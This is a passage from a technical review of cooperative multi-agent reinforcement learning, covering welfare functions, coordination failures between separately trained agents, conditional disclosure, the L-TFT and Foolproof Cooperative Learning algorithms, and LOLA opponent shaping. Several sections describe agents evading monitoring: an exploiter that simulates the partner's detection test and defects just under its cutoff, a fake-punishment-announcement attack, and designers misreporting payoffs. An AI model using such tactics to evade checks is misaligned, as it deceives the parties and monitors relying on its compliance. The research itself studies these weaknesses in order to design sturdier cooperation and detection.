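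The sum and the minimum depend on the units of each agent's payoffs. Multiplying all of B's payoffs by 10 doesn't change what B's designer prefers, but the sums become 16 for X and 33 for Y, and the minimums become 6 and 3, so both rankings reverse. The products become 60 and 90, so Y stays ahead. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) reports the same contrast in an experiment where one agent gathered three kinds of resource. An agent trained on a weighted sum tended to neglect swords, but raising the reward for a sword to 50 made it switch to swords and ignore gems. An agent trained on the Nash product gathered a similar mix before and after the change.

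The product also has drawbacks. It depends on the disagreement point. If A could get 2.5 without any agreement, X would score 3.5 and Y only 1.5. Raising what an outcome pays one agent can also hurt the other. If X paid A 9 instead of 6, the product would be highest when the agents chose X half the time, and B's average would fall from 2.5 to 2. The egalitarian function avoids this here, because it still chooses Y. A fourth function, due to Kalai and Smorodinsky, gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain. It is unaffected by units, but it would also lower B's average after the same change, from about 2.14 to 2, and its ranking of two outcomes can change when a third becomes available. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (2021), an earlier working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, notes that no function has all these properties and that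 experiments on which function people prefer are inconclusive.

Designers can still rule out some targets. Suppose the choice is between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial welfare function gives (1, 11) the same score as (11, 1), which is worse for both agents than (15, 10). So no impartial function that gives a higher score when every agent is better off can rank (1, 11) above (15, 10). In symmetric games, where the agents could swap payoffs, a fair coin toss between the best outcomes is a natural compromise, and Stastny and colleagues argue that it is optimal under every impartial function. Reasonable designers are most likely to disagree in asymmetric games such as the choice between X and Y.

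### Agents that enforce different standards

Suppose A's designer chose the sum and B's designer chose the minimum. A's agent aims for X and B's agent for Y, so they fail to match in the first round. If each agent punishes any departure from its own target, both start punishing, although neither was trying to exploit the other.

Stastny and colleagues derive a limit on what such a pair can earn, assuming that each target is an equilibrium enforced by punishment. When A's agent plays its half of the X equilibrium against B's half of the Y equilibrium, A is in effect deviating from Y. Deviating from an equilibrium cannot raise a player's payoff, so A gets at most 3, its payoff under Y. By the same reasoning, B gets at most 1, its payoff under X. Each agent therefore does no better than if it had accepted the other's target, and it can do much worse. If both agents respond to a deviation by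 holding the other's payoff down forever, then from some round onwards neither earns more than it could secure against a hostile partner.

Stastny and colleagues tested two algorithms that reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The first, LOLA, has no explicit welfare function. The second, a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's approximate Markov tit-for-tat, trains one policy to maximise a chosen welfare function and another to punish. The welfare function could be the sum of the agents' rewards or an *inequity-averse* function, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between their recent rewards. They compared *self-play*, in which the two agents' policies came from one training run, with *cross-play*, in which they came from separate runs. Cross-play is closer to what happens when two organisations train their agents independently.

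The simplest test was a repeated game that paid (4, 1) if both agents chose the first action, (2, 2) if both chose the second and (0, 0) otherwise. The working draft gives these average payoffs for approximate Markov tit-for-tat over 40 training runs:

| Welfare functions | Training | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the sum | Same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both use the sum | Separate runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
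| Both inequity-averse | Same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both inequity-averse | Separate runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | Separate runs | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents with the same welfare function lost almost no payoff by being trained separately. When their welfare functions differed, they earned nothing, even though this game offers no reward for defecting and neither agent punished the other. They kept choosing different actions because the algorithm had no way to respond to a partner with a different welfare function.

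LOLA's results suggest that agreeing on an algorithm is not enough either. Its training runs settled on different payoffs for the two players, roughly (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2). The players' average payoffs fell from 2.69 and 1.34 when their policies came from the same run to 1.30 and 0.70 when they came from different runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA policies from different runs still cooperated, so a researcher who tested only that game would miss the problem.

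Agents mistook disagreement for defection in a variant of the Coin Game. Two coins appear at a time. The agents can take the "cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together, and it gives one of them a larger reward. Only the agent of the matching colour can take the other coin. The sum of rewards is highest if the agents always take the cooperation coin, while the inequity-averse function allows the less favoured agent to take the other coin now and then. Stastny and colleagues scored each pair from 0 for complete failure to 1 for an outcome that is optimal under at least one of the two functions. Pairs scored 0.82 when both agents used the sum and 0.95 when both used the inequity-averse function. When player 1 used the sum and player 2 the inequity-averse function, the score was 0.12, but with the roles reversed it was 0.92. This is probably because the functions conflict only when each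 agent uses the one that favours it. With the roles reversed, each agent would be offering more than the other required.

### Accepting several welfare functions

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to give each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one of them and watches its partner. If the partner's behaviour fits a different function in the set, the agent draws again from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits no function in the set. In the Coin Game variant, the worst pairing improved from 0.12 to 0.69 when player 2 accepted both functions, and to 0.91 when player 1 did so instead. In the simple repeated game, coordination failed only if the two sets had no function in common.

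The cost is that a flexible agent gives an inflexible partner whatever it insists on. The working draft describes a protocol in which the agents announce their sets, draw a function at random from the overlap, and fall back on a default if there is none. In the example with projects X and Y, with (0, 0) as the default, the designers would face this game:

| | B accepts X or Y | B insists on Y |
|---|---|---|
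| **A accepts X or Y** | 4.5, 2 | 3, 3 |
| **A insists on X** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |

A's designer gains by being flexible if B's designer insists on Y, since 3 is better than 0, but gains by insisting if B's designer is flexible. Mutual flexibility is therefore not an equilibrium, and in each equilibrium without random choices, one designer insists and the other gives way. Each designer has a reason to insist first and hope the other adapts, but if both insist, both get nothing. Accepting several functions protects against honest differences of opinion but does not remove this conflict of interest. Agreeing on one function before training would avoid the risk of both insisting, though Stastny and colleagues expect full coordination to become impractical as systems grow more complex.

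### Why the sum is easier to train on

The choice of welfare function also affects training. Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which breaks a long problem into single steps. The value of a state $s$ is the highest possible total of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state $s'$:

$$V(s)=\max_a\big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\,\big].$$

This works because the rewards are added together. Past rewards raise the total by the same amount whatever the agent does next, so the agent can ignore them. The utilitarian function keeps this property, so a designer can add the two agents' rewards at every step and use a standard algorithm, as Clifton and Riché did.

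With the Nash product, the best action can depend on past rewards. Fan and colleagues show this with an example. In a two-agent version, a coin toss gives 1 point to A or B, and the learner then decides who gets another point. Giving it to the loser makes the product $1\times1=1$, while giving it to the winner makes it $2\times0=0$. The sum is 2 either way. But the state is the same after either toss, so a policy that looks only at the current state chooses correctly half the time at best. Training on the product of each step's rewards wouldn't help, because each step rewards only one agent and this product is always 0.

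Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, therefore keeps a running total of each agent's reward. For every action, it estimates each agent's future reward, adds it to that agent's total so far, and chooses the action whose resulting totals have the highest welfare. In two simulated environments, it achieved a higher Nash welfare than the alternatives they tried, including the best weighted sum. Its estimates always converge, but not necessarily to those of an optimal policy. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in every problem, unless P = NP. Their proof allows any number of agents, so the problem may be easier with only two designers.

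Another part of the difficulty comes from scoring each episode separately. A policy that gives everything to A in half the episodes and everything to B in the rest has a product of 0 every time, even though both agents expect the same. Stastny and colleagues' definition multiplies *expected* payoffs instead, and under that definition such a policy can score well. For small, fully known environments, this version has an efficient solution. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the frequency of each action in each state as the quantity to optimise. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the slope of the product with respect to one of these frequencies is

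$$w_{\text{Nash}}\left(\frac{r_A}{V_A}+\frac{r_B}{V_B}\right).$$

So a small change that raises the product also raises a weighted sum of the agents' rewards, with more weight on agents that currently get less. The weights have to change as the payoffs do. At the best mix of X and Y, where A averages 3.75 and B averages 2.5, the bracket equals 2 for both projects, so training on those fixed weights would not hold an agent to choosing X exactly a quarter of the time.

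These obstacles influenced the experiments. In the working draft, Stastny and colleagues explain that they chose the sum and the inequity-averse function largely because both have a Bellman equation, not because either is a particularly compelling standard of fairness.

### Misstating one's payoffs

A welfare function takes both agents' payoffs as inputs, and the experiments above gave each agent the other's true reward function. Separate designers would have to tell each other their agents' reward functions, and Clifton and Riché point out that each designer could gain by misrepresenting their own agent's rewards.

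If the designers agree to maximise the sum of payoffs, either one can change which outcome has the highest sum by misreporting its agent's payoffs, as in Shah and Marden's example. When B's designer triples B's payoffs in its report, the sums become 9 for X and 12 for Y, so the agents switch to Y and B's true payoff rises from 1 to 3.

The Nash product is immune to this lie but not to others. If the agents can alternate, the true product is highest when they choose X a quarter of the time. If B's designer reports that X is worth 0 to B, the agents never choose X, and B's true average rises from 2.5 to 3. If A's designer instead claims that A would get 2 without an agreement, the agents choose X in seven rounds out of twelve, and A's true average rises from 3.75 to 4.75.

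Verifiable evidence would prevent such lies, but a designer may be unwilling to provide it. An inspection that confirms what an agent's rewards are might also expose weaknesses that the other side could exploit.

### Disclosing only to a committed partner

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proposes disclosing private information only to a party that has committed to use it cooperatively. Each player has a *type*, which contains everything it knows privately, and submits a *commitment device*. The device determines whether the player discloses its type and how it acts, and both can depend on the other players' devices.

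The main theorem describes which payoffs such devices can sustain. A pair of payoffs must be *feasible*, meaning that some joint policy would produce it if the players knew each other's types. It must also be *interim individually rational*. For player 1, this means that player 2 has a punishment $\tau_2$, which may depend on player 2's own type $t_2$ but not on player 1's type $t_1$, such that for every $t_1$

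$$x_1(t_1)\;\ge\;\max_{a_1}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u_1(t_1,t_2,a_1,\tau_2)\,\big|\,t_1\big].$$

The left side is the payoff player 1 expects from the agreement, and the right side is the most it can expect while player 2 punishes it. The same must hold for player 2. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a pair of payoffs can result from an equilibrium between commitment devices if and only if it meets both conditions.

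The proof constructs a device that discloses its player's type and carries out its part of the joint policy if the other player has submitted the agreed device. Otherwise, it discloses nothing and punishes the other player. A player that submits anything else is therefore punished without learning the other's type, and by the inequality it can't expect to gain.

In earlier work by Forges, players could make conditional commitments but could not prove their types. An equilibrium therefore had to be *incentive compatible*, meaning that no type would gain by pretending to be another. This requirement rules out some efficient agreements. Verified disclosure removes the requirement, because a player can stay silent about its type but cannot pretend to be another.

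In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and if country 2 refuses, they fight for the whole. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong, but country 1 does not. The following numbers fit the formulas in an earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022). Country 2 wins a war with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and country 1 considers a strong and a weak army equally likely.

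A weak country 2 would accept 0.3, since it expects $0.4-0.1=0.3$ from fighting, and a strong one would accept 0.6. Offering 0.3 gives country 1 an expected $0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.2=0.45$, compared with 0.4 from offering 0.6, so country 1 offers 0.3. If country 2 is strong, it refuses and they fight. Country 1 then expects 0.2 and country 2 expects 0.6, so war destroys a fifth of the total value.

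A strong country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 would raise its offer to 0.6 and then attack the weak point. Country 2 would be worse off than if it had refused inspection and fought, so it refuses. With commitment devices, it can admit the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to offer 0.7 and not to attack. Country 1 then keeps 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would get from fighting, and country 2 gets 0.7 instead of 0.6. A weak country 2 would also like to receive 0.7, but inspection would reveal its weakness.

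Conditional disclosure is necessary in this example only because the inspectors cannot check the army without finding the weak point. If they could check its strength separately, a strong country 2 would prove its strength, and country 1 would conclude from a refusal that country 2 was weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems could face the same problem, because sharing source code or a neural network's parameters may reveal more than the fact being verified.

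The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The players can prove their types.
- They start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is.
- Their commitments are binding, and the devices can recognise each other.
- They can coordinate random choices through a shared signal.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that today's institutions and AI systems lack the transparency and the ability to commit that this requires. Proof is especially hard when the private information is what a designer wants. Inspectors could read the reward function in an agent's code, but a designer can write one that differs from the designer's real interests. Sharing code to prove a commitment might also expose the private information that the commitment is meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the commitment and the private information in separate modules, or letting copies of the agents inspect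 each other inside a secure container that releases only the agreed outputs.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the designers still need a welfare function to choose between X and Y. Both satisfy the theorem's conditions, so commitment devices could sustain either project.

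## Punishing an agent that stops learning cooperatively

A designer who has agreed on a welfare function can still deploy a selfish learner. Clifton and Riché designed learning tit-for-tat, or L-TFT, to remove the incentive to do so. An L-TFT agent punishes its partner for a while if the partner does not seem to be learning the welfare-optimal policy. Lerer and Peysakhovich's approximate Markov tit-for-tat works similarly but learns its cooperative and punishing policies before deployment. L-TFT learns both while it plays, so it has to evaluate a partner whose policy is also still changing. A cooperative learner may defect early on because it is exploring, and a selfish one may cooperate by chance. L-TFT therefore tests whether the partner's behaviour is consistent with a cooperative learner's at that stage of training.

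How easily an agent can tell whether its partner is still using the agreed learning algorithm depends on what the agent can observe. Under *perfect policy monitoring*, it can tell after every step whether the partner's action came from that algorithm. Under *imperfect policy monitoring*, it sees only the actions and has to infer the algorithm behind them.

### When each agent can check the other's learning

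Clifton and Riché, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a draft from June 2020, treat the perfect case first. Both agents run the same cooperative learning algorithm on the same history of states, actions and rewards, so each can calculate which policy the other should be using. They divide time into blocks. Block $b$ has $M_b$ steps for learning, followed by $N_b$ steps for playing what the agent has learned:

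- If the partner complied throughout the previous block, the agent spends the learning steps improving its estimate of the welfare-optimal policy and then plays that policy.
- If the partner deviated at any point in the previous block, the agent spends the learning steps working out how to hold the partner's payoff down and then plays the resulting punishment policy.

After a punishment block, the agent returns to cooperation. Punishing forever would also deter deviations, but Clifton and Riché wanted the algorithm to be forgiving. Forgiving after one block means that both policies must become accurate within a single block, or the punishment might not hurt enough.

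Their theorem states that two such algorithms form a learning equilibrium, and that the agents converge to a pair of policies that is at least locally welfare-optimal, meaning that no small change would raise welfare. Four of its assumptions matter most:

- **Punishment hurts.** Each agent must get less under punishment than under any welfare-optimal pair of policies. This holds in the prisoner's dilemma but fails if the best total leaves one agent below its maximin value, which is the case where Brafman and Tennenholtz needed side payments.
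- **Learning works.** The estimates of the cooperative and punishment policies must approach their targets reasonably fast. Researchers have proved such guarantees for single agents and for games of pure conflict, and punishing a partner is a game of pure conflict.
- **Learning takes up a vanishing share of the time.** If block $b$ has $b$ learning steps and $b^2$ playing steps, learning takes up 12.5% of the first ten blocks but only 1.5% of the first hundred.
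- **No mistake is permanent.** Whatever the agents do, the influence of the starting state must fade at a steady rate, a property called uniform ergodicity. Clifton and Riché call this assumption unrealistic and perhaps the most important shortcoming of their framework. An agent that can go bankrupt violates it.

The proof follows a deviator's long-run average reward. The learning steps drop out because their share vanishes. In the rest of each block, the average approaches the cooperative payoff $V^C$ or the punishment payoff $V^P$. If the partner deviates in a share $f$ of the blocks, its long-run gain over complying is therefore at most

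$$f\,(V^P-V^C),$$

which is negative whenever $f$ is above zero.

### How long a punishment has to last

This calculation assumes that a deviator gets only the cooperative payoff in the block where it deviates. It can get more, because the punishment starts only in the next block. Take Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma again (−1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for exploiting and −3 for being exploited). Suppose the cooperative policy simply cooperates and neighbouring blocks are about equally long, as they are in the schedule above once $b$ is large. A deviator that defects throughout one block and is punished throughout the next averages $(0-2)/2=-1$, the same as it would get by complying. If the payoff for exploiting were 0.5 instead of 0, it would average −0.75 and so do better by deviating.

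So the theorem also requires punishment to last long enough to cancel the gain. Blocks that double in length each time would satisfy this condition in this example. In the October 2020 version, Clifton and Riché leave out the theorem and say only that L-TFT approximates a welfare-optimal learning equilibrium.

Jacq and colleagues calculate the length explicitly in Foolproof Cooperative Learning. If a player gets $V^d$ by defecting, $V^c$ by cooperating and $V^r$ while the others retaliate, they repeat the retaliation

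$$K=\left\lceil\frac{V^d-V^c}{V^c-V^r}\right\rceil$$

times, where the brackets mean rounding up. For the payoffs above, $K$ is 1, which only makes defecting no better than cooperating. If exploiting pays 0.5, the fraction is 1.5 and $K$ is 2. In their experiments, Jacq and colleagues added one more retaliation than the formula requires, which made the algorithm considerably more robust to selfish learners.

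### Inferring cooperation from actions

An agent without access to its partner's policy has to compare explanations of what the partner does. In the October version, the agents use double deep Q-networks, a standard method in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action. They pick actions at random, favouring those with higher estimates. A number called the *temperature* controls how strongly they favour them. At a high temperature the choice is almost uniform, and at a low one the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. The temperature falls over time on a known schedule, but its starting value is private.

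Each L-TFT agent maintains four things:

1. a cooperative policy, which it trains on the sum of both agents' rewards;
2. a punishment policy, which it trains on the partner's reward with the sign reversed;
3. a model of the partner as a cooperator, which assumes that the partner trains the same kind of network on the same sum and leaves only the starting temperature to estimate;
4. a flexible model of the partner, a network that learns to predict the partner's actions in each state without assuming anything about their purpose.

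If the partner is cooperating, the cooperative model should predict its actions about as well as the flexible model. At the end of each 20-step episode, the agent computes the average log probability that each model gave to the partner's recent actions, and subtracts the flexible model's average from the cooperative model's. A negative difference is evidence of defection, but it could be due to chance. The agent therefore *bootstraps* the difference by drawing random samples from its recorded values, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference for each sample. In the June draft, Clifton and Riché drew 50 samples of 20 observations from the last 200.

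A cutoff $q$ determines how much evidence the agent needs. The agent takes the $q$-th quantile of these differences, averages it over recent tests to make it more stable, and concludes that the partner is defecting if the result is below zero. With $q=0.95$, roughly 95% of the samples must favour the flexible model, while with $q=0.55$ a little over half is enough. A lower $q$ therefore makes the test stricter on the partner.

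Punishment lasts one episode, and the punishing agent announces it. Without the announcement, the partner would see a sudden departure from the cooperative policy and punish it in turn, so two cooperative agents could end up retaliating against each other. An L-TFT agent that receives the announcement does not retaliate or use that episode to update its models of the partner.

### The experiments of 2020

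Clifton and Riché tested L-TFT with $q=0.95$ in the prisoner's dilemma above, with a little noise added to the rewards, and in the Coin Game. Two L-TFT agents learned to cooperate in both games. In the June draft, which used a different base algorithm for the Coin Game, the agents ended up taking only coins of their own colour.

L-TFT detected and punished the naive learner's defection. In the June experiments, this led to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, it lowered the naive learner's payoff but left L-TFT with very low payoffs too. Clifton and Riché expected this, since the punishments that support equilibria in ordinary repeated games can also lower everyone's payoffs. L-TFT therefore protects a designer mainly by deterring the other designer before deployment, since punishment did not make a naive learner cooperate once it was in the game.

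Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that has access to $q$ and simulates L-TFT's test on its own behaviour. It acts selfishly when it predicts it will pass the test and cooperates otherwise. In both games, L-TFT and this exploiter eventually reached cooperation, apparently because the exploiter came to predict that any defection would fail the test.

Clifton and Riché report in the June draft that they had to tune many settings to get these results. The test became unstable when the predicted policies were nearly deterministic, because a single unexpected action then counted as overwhelming evidence against the partner. In the Coin Game, two routes to a coin can be equally short, and an innocent partner that took the unexpected route would look like a defector. To avoid this, they kept the policies partly random, and in October they also treated actions with nearly equal estimated values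 as equal.

A related problem appeared in later tests of approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Stastny and colleagues (2021) first used long simulated continuations of the game to estimate how much a partner gained by deviating. These estimates were so noisy that the agent detected defections that had not happened. They then switched to comparing only the immediate reward from the partner's actual action with that from the cooperative action.

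### A game over how strict to be

The exploiter in these experiments knew the cutoff, but a rival designer would have to guess it. Clifton and Riché therefore set up a game in which designer 1 chooses L-TFT with a cutoff of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.95. Designer 2 chooses either L-TFT with one of these cutoffs or an exploiter built to beat one of them. The payoffs are averages over 4,000 steps and ten runs. Four of the eighteen combinations decide the outcome:

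| | Designer 2: L-TFT, $q=0.55$ | Designer 2: exploiter of $q=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer 1: L-TFT, $q=0.55$** | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| **Designer 1: L-TFT, $q=0.95$** | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.41, −0.98 |

If designer 1 uses the lenient test, designer 2 does better with the exploiter. Designer 1 then prefers the strict test, which catches the exploiter and cuts its payoff to −1.81. Designer 2 therefore goes back to L-TFT, and designer 1 prefers the lenient test again. In the only equilibrium, both designers randomize. Designer 1 chooses the lenient test with probability 0.88 and the strict test otherwise, while designer 2 chooses L-TFT with probability 0.88 and the exploiter otherwise. This is the equilibrium mentioned earlier, with expected payoffs of −1.23 and −1.08.

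These probabilities are rough because they depend on payoff differences as small as 0.07, while the standard errors are up to 0.1. The broader result, that L-TFT loses some payoff in a short deployment but stays well above mutual defection, is less sensitive to noise.

A designer can benefit from a stricter test even when neither agent is an exploiter. Two L-TFT agents with the lenient test get −1.11 each. If designer 1 alone switches to the strict test, agent 1 gets −0.98 and agent 2 gets −1.38. The likely reason is false alarms. An agent keeps cooperating when its partner announces a punishment, so in those rounds the punishing agent gets 0 and the other gets −3. An oversensitive test then lets an agent defect while appearing to enforce cooperation.

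These differences disappeared in longer runs, where every combination averaged within 0.03 of −1 over the last ten episodes.

### False alarms and missed defections

A simpler test shows why no cutoff is free of errors. Suppose that an honest partner defects in 5% of steps because it is exploring, while a cheat defects in 25%. The agent counts defections over a 20-step episode and punishes if they reach some threshold. Binomial probabilities give the following error rates:

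| Defections that trigger punishment | Honest partner punished | Cheat missed | Defections an exploiter can get away with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 2% | 1 |
| 3 | 8% | 9% | 2 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 23% | 3 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 41% | 4 |

Over 200 episodes, the same length as the designers' game, a threshold of 3 leads to about 15 undeserved punishments. A threshold of 5 makes them rare, but an exploiter that knows the threshold can defect four times in every episode without risking punishment. This raises the exploiter's average payoff by 0.2 per step and lowers the partner's by 0.4.

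More data reduces both errors. If the agent counts defections over 100 steps and punishes at 12 or more, it punishes an honest partner 0.4% of the time and misses the cheat 0.04% of the time. But the cheat then goes unpunished for 100 steps.

L-TFT also repeats its test after every episode, so an honest partner becomes more likely to fail at least once as the game goes on. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) avoids this problem with a running score that starts at 1. After each action, the monitor multiplies the score by the probability of that action under a suspected deviation, divided by its probability under the agreed policy. In the example, each defection multiplies the score by 5 and each cooperation by about 0.79. An honest partner's expected score stays at 1, so the score has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however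 long the game lasts. By the paper's bound, the cheat's score takes at most 28 steps on average to reach 100.

Smaller deviations take much longer to detect. Gauthier and colleagues show that detection time grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the deviation, and confirm this in a simulated game of grid soccer. If the gain per step is proportional to $\varepsilon$, an agent that deviates half as much goes undetected for four times as long and gains twice as much in total.

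Slow detection also weakens deterrence. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who cooperate until a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that everyone is complying, and then punish forever. If detection takes $\tau$ rounds on average, the discount factor raised to the power $\tau$ must exceed a threshold. For the prisoner's dilemma above, with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and a 1% lifetime risk of a false alarm, that threshold is 0.51. The discount factor must therefore be at least 0.51 if detection takes one round, and about 0.976 if it takes 28.

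Capitaine and colleagues offer two versions of the test. The first limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole game, but its equilibrium guarantee covers only players who deviate in the same way every round. It therefore doesn't cover Clifton and Riché's exploiter, which changes its behaviour according to the state of the test. The second version tests separate batches of rounds and can deter any pattern of deviation, but it has no overall limit on false alarms. Like Gauthier and colleagues, Capitaine and colleagues test against a fixed policy that the monitor knows, whereas L-TFT has to estimate a policy that is still changing. Gauthier and colleagues leave open how learning agents would respond to detection.

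### Foolproof Cooperative Learning

Exploration causes much of the difficulty, because an exploring partner can look like a defector. Jacq and colleagues remove this ambiguity by giving all agents the same seed for their random number generators, so every agent knows which steps are for exploring. At any other step, an action that departs from the cooperative policy is a defection, so the agents need no statistical test.

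With two players, each agent learns five tables of values: one for cooperating, one for retaliating against each player, and one for the most each player could gain by defecting. The last four determine how to retaliate and for how long. The proof that this algorithm is a learning equilibrium covers only symmetric games, where symmetry also determines how to divide the gains. In one variant of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 10 and its partner gets −3, while each gets −1 if both cooperate. The agents take turns defecting and average 3.5 each.

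In simulations of matrix games and small grid worlds, selfish learners never scored higher against Foolproof Cooperative Learning than another copy of the algorithm did. In one three-player game, players who all share a cake get a third each, while a lone robber gets half. A selfish Q-learner facing two cooperative agents learned to share. Retaliation therefore led this learner to cooperate, which it did not do with the naive learners in Clifton and Riché's experiments.

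Foolproof Cooperative Learning relies on more coordination between designers than L-TFT, because it needs a shared seed and a symmetric game and L-TFT needs neither. Jacq and colleagues note that agents without a shared seed would again have to work out whether a deviation was exploration or selfishness. The method's value tables also suit only small environments, and Jacq and colleagues did not test it against an opponent built to exploit it.

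### Which assumptions can be relaxed

Clifton and Riché's agents must know which class of cooperative algorithms to expect. In the first experiments, each agent also knew its partner's learning rate (the size of its update steps). In the June draft, each agent instead keeps a set of guesses about that rate, creates new ones by randomly scaling the best, and discards old or poorly fitting ones. Agents could estimate other unknown settings the same way. But a cooperator with an entirely unfamiliar algorithm would still look like a defector, and each addition to the accepted class makes it easier for a selfish learner to pass as a member.

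The assumption that agents know each other's rewards is harder to give up, and Clifton and Riché consider it perhaps their most restrictive. L-TFT uses the partner's rewards to train both its cooperative and its punishment policy. Only detection can work without them. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026), each agent holds a belief about the other's policy, tests it against noisy signals at the end of each epoch, and draws a new belief if the test fails. An agent also abandons accurate beliefs more often when its own payoff is low. With suitable settings, play is therefore almost always near equilibria that maximize the lowest payoff. This result describes play when every agent follows the procedure, which is a weaker property than a learning equilibrium.

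Agents need some information about their partners. Shah and Marden prove that if agents see only their own actions and payoffs, no algorithm reliably maximises welfare when one partner is faulty. In their prisoner's dilemma, when one agent is stuck on cooperating, the other learns to exploit it, even though its algorithm is designed to maximise total payoff.

Extending L-TFT beyond two players would require more tests. Capitaine and colleagues divide the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of players, so each test needs stronger evidence. Groups can also deviate together, which Foolproof Cooperative Learning does not handle. An agent would lose a lot of reward by punishing many partners. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), agents give up reward to punish, and they punish a partner less often if earlier punishments did not reduce its defections.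 This avoids the kind of losses that L-TFT suffered against naive learners, but it gives a designer a reason to deploy an agent that ignores punishment.

The assumption that punishment is announced is the easiest of these to abuse. An L-TFT agent neither retaliates nor updates its models while its partner announces that it is punishing, and the algorithm doesn't check whether the partner had grounds to punish. A selfish agent could therefore announce a punishment in every episode and defect freely. The 2020 experiments did not test this attack, because their exploiter chose only between cooperative and selfish actions. To prevent it, an agent could run the partner's test on its own recent behaviour, as the exploiter does, and accept a punishment only if that behaviour would have failed the test. The designers would then have to agree on the test's cutoff as well as the algorithm, and an exploiter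 that knows the cutoff can defect right up to it.

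## Steering the other agent's next learning step

A LOLA agent pursues only its own reward, but its updates take into account how its policy affects what its partner learns next. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*, even when the "opponent" is an agent to cooperate with. Unlike L-TFT and Foolproof Cooperative Learning, LOLA has no explicit rules for cooperating and punishing that the designers have to agree on beforehand.

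### The term that LOLA adds

A naive learner follows the slope of its current reward $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ and treats its partner's policy as fixed. A LOLA agent follows the slope of the reward it would get after its partner's next update, $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$. Foerster and colleagues assume that the partner is a naive learner, so that

$$\Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

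Here $\eta$ is the *look-ahead rate*, the step size that the agent attributes to its partner. For a small step, the reward after the update is approximately

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^\top\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

The partner's step $\Delta\theta^2$ itself depends on $\theta^1$, because the agent's behaviour determines which changes pay off for its partner. Differentiating through that dependence gives the LOLA update:

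$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\Big[\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^\top\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2\Big].$$

The first term in the bracket is the naive gradient. The second multiplies how much a change in the partner's policy would affect the agent's reward by how much a change in the agent's policy would alter the partner's gradient. Foerster and colleagues leave out a further term for how $\theta^1$ changes the value of the partner's step to the agent, though some later papers keep it.

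In the earlier reciprocity example, A cooperates at rate $q+ry$ when B cooperates at rate $y$. Each unit of B's cooperation brings A 2 and costs it $r$ in return, and each unit of A's reciprocity $r$ raises B's slope, $2r-1$, by 2. LOLA's slope in $r$ is therefore

$$-y+2\eta(2-r).$$

At $y=0.5$ and $r=0$, this slope is $-0.5+4\eta$. The naive slope is −0.5, so a naive learner never starts to reciprocate, while a LOLA agent does once $\eta$ exceeds 0.125. (Including the omitted term changes the correction to $5\eta$ and the threshold to 0.1.) The slope in $q$ stays at −1 because unconditional cooperation gives B no incentive to cooperate, so LOLA favours reciprocity over generosity.

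If the agents play only one round, A has nothing to respond to and can only choose a fixed cooperation rate $x$. B's payoff is then $2x-y$, and its slope in $y$ is −1 whatever A does. The correction is therefore zero, and LOLA defects as a naive learner would. Shaping in this game depends on memory, since only a policy that responds to B's moves can change what B gains by cooperating. With the other common payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0, B gains more by defecting the more A cooperates, so the one-round correction pushes A further towards defection.

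### How far ahead to look

The first push towards reciprocity does not guarantee a cooperative outcome. Suppose A uses LOLA and B is a naive learner, starting from the same point as in the earlier table ($q=0$, $r=0.8$, $y=0.5$) and again with steps of 0.1. The outcome depends on A's look-ahead rate:

| Look-ahead rate $\eta$ | A's final reciprocity | B's final cooperation | A's payoff | B's payoff |
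|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | keeps cycling | keeps cycling | – | – |
| 0.35 | 0.57 | 1 | 1.43 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

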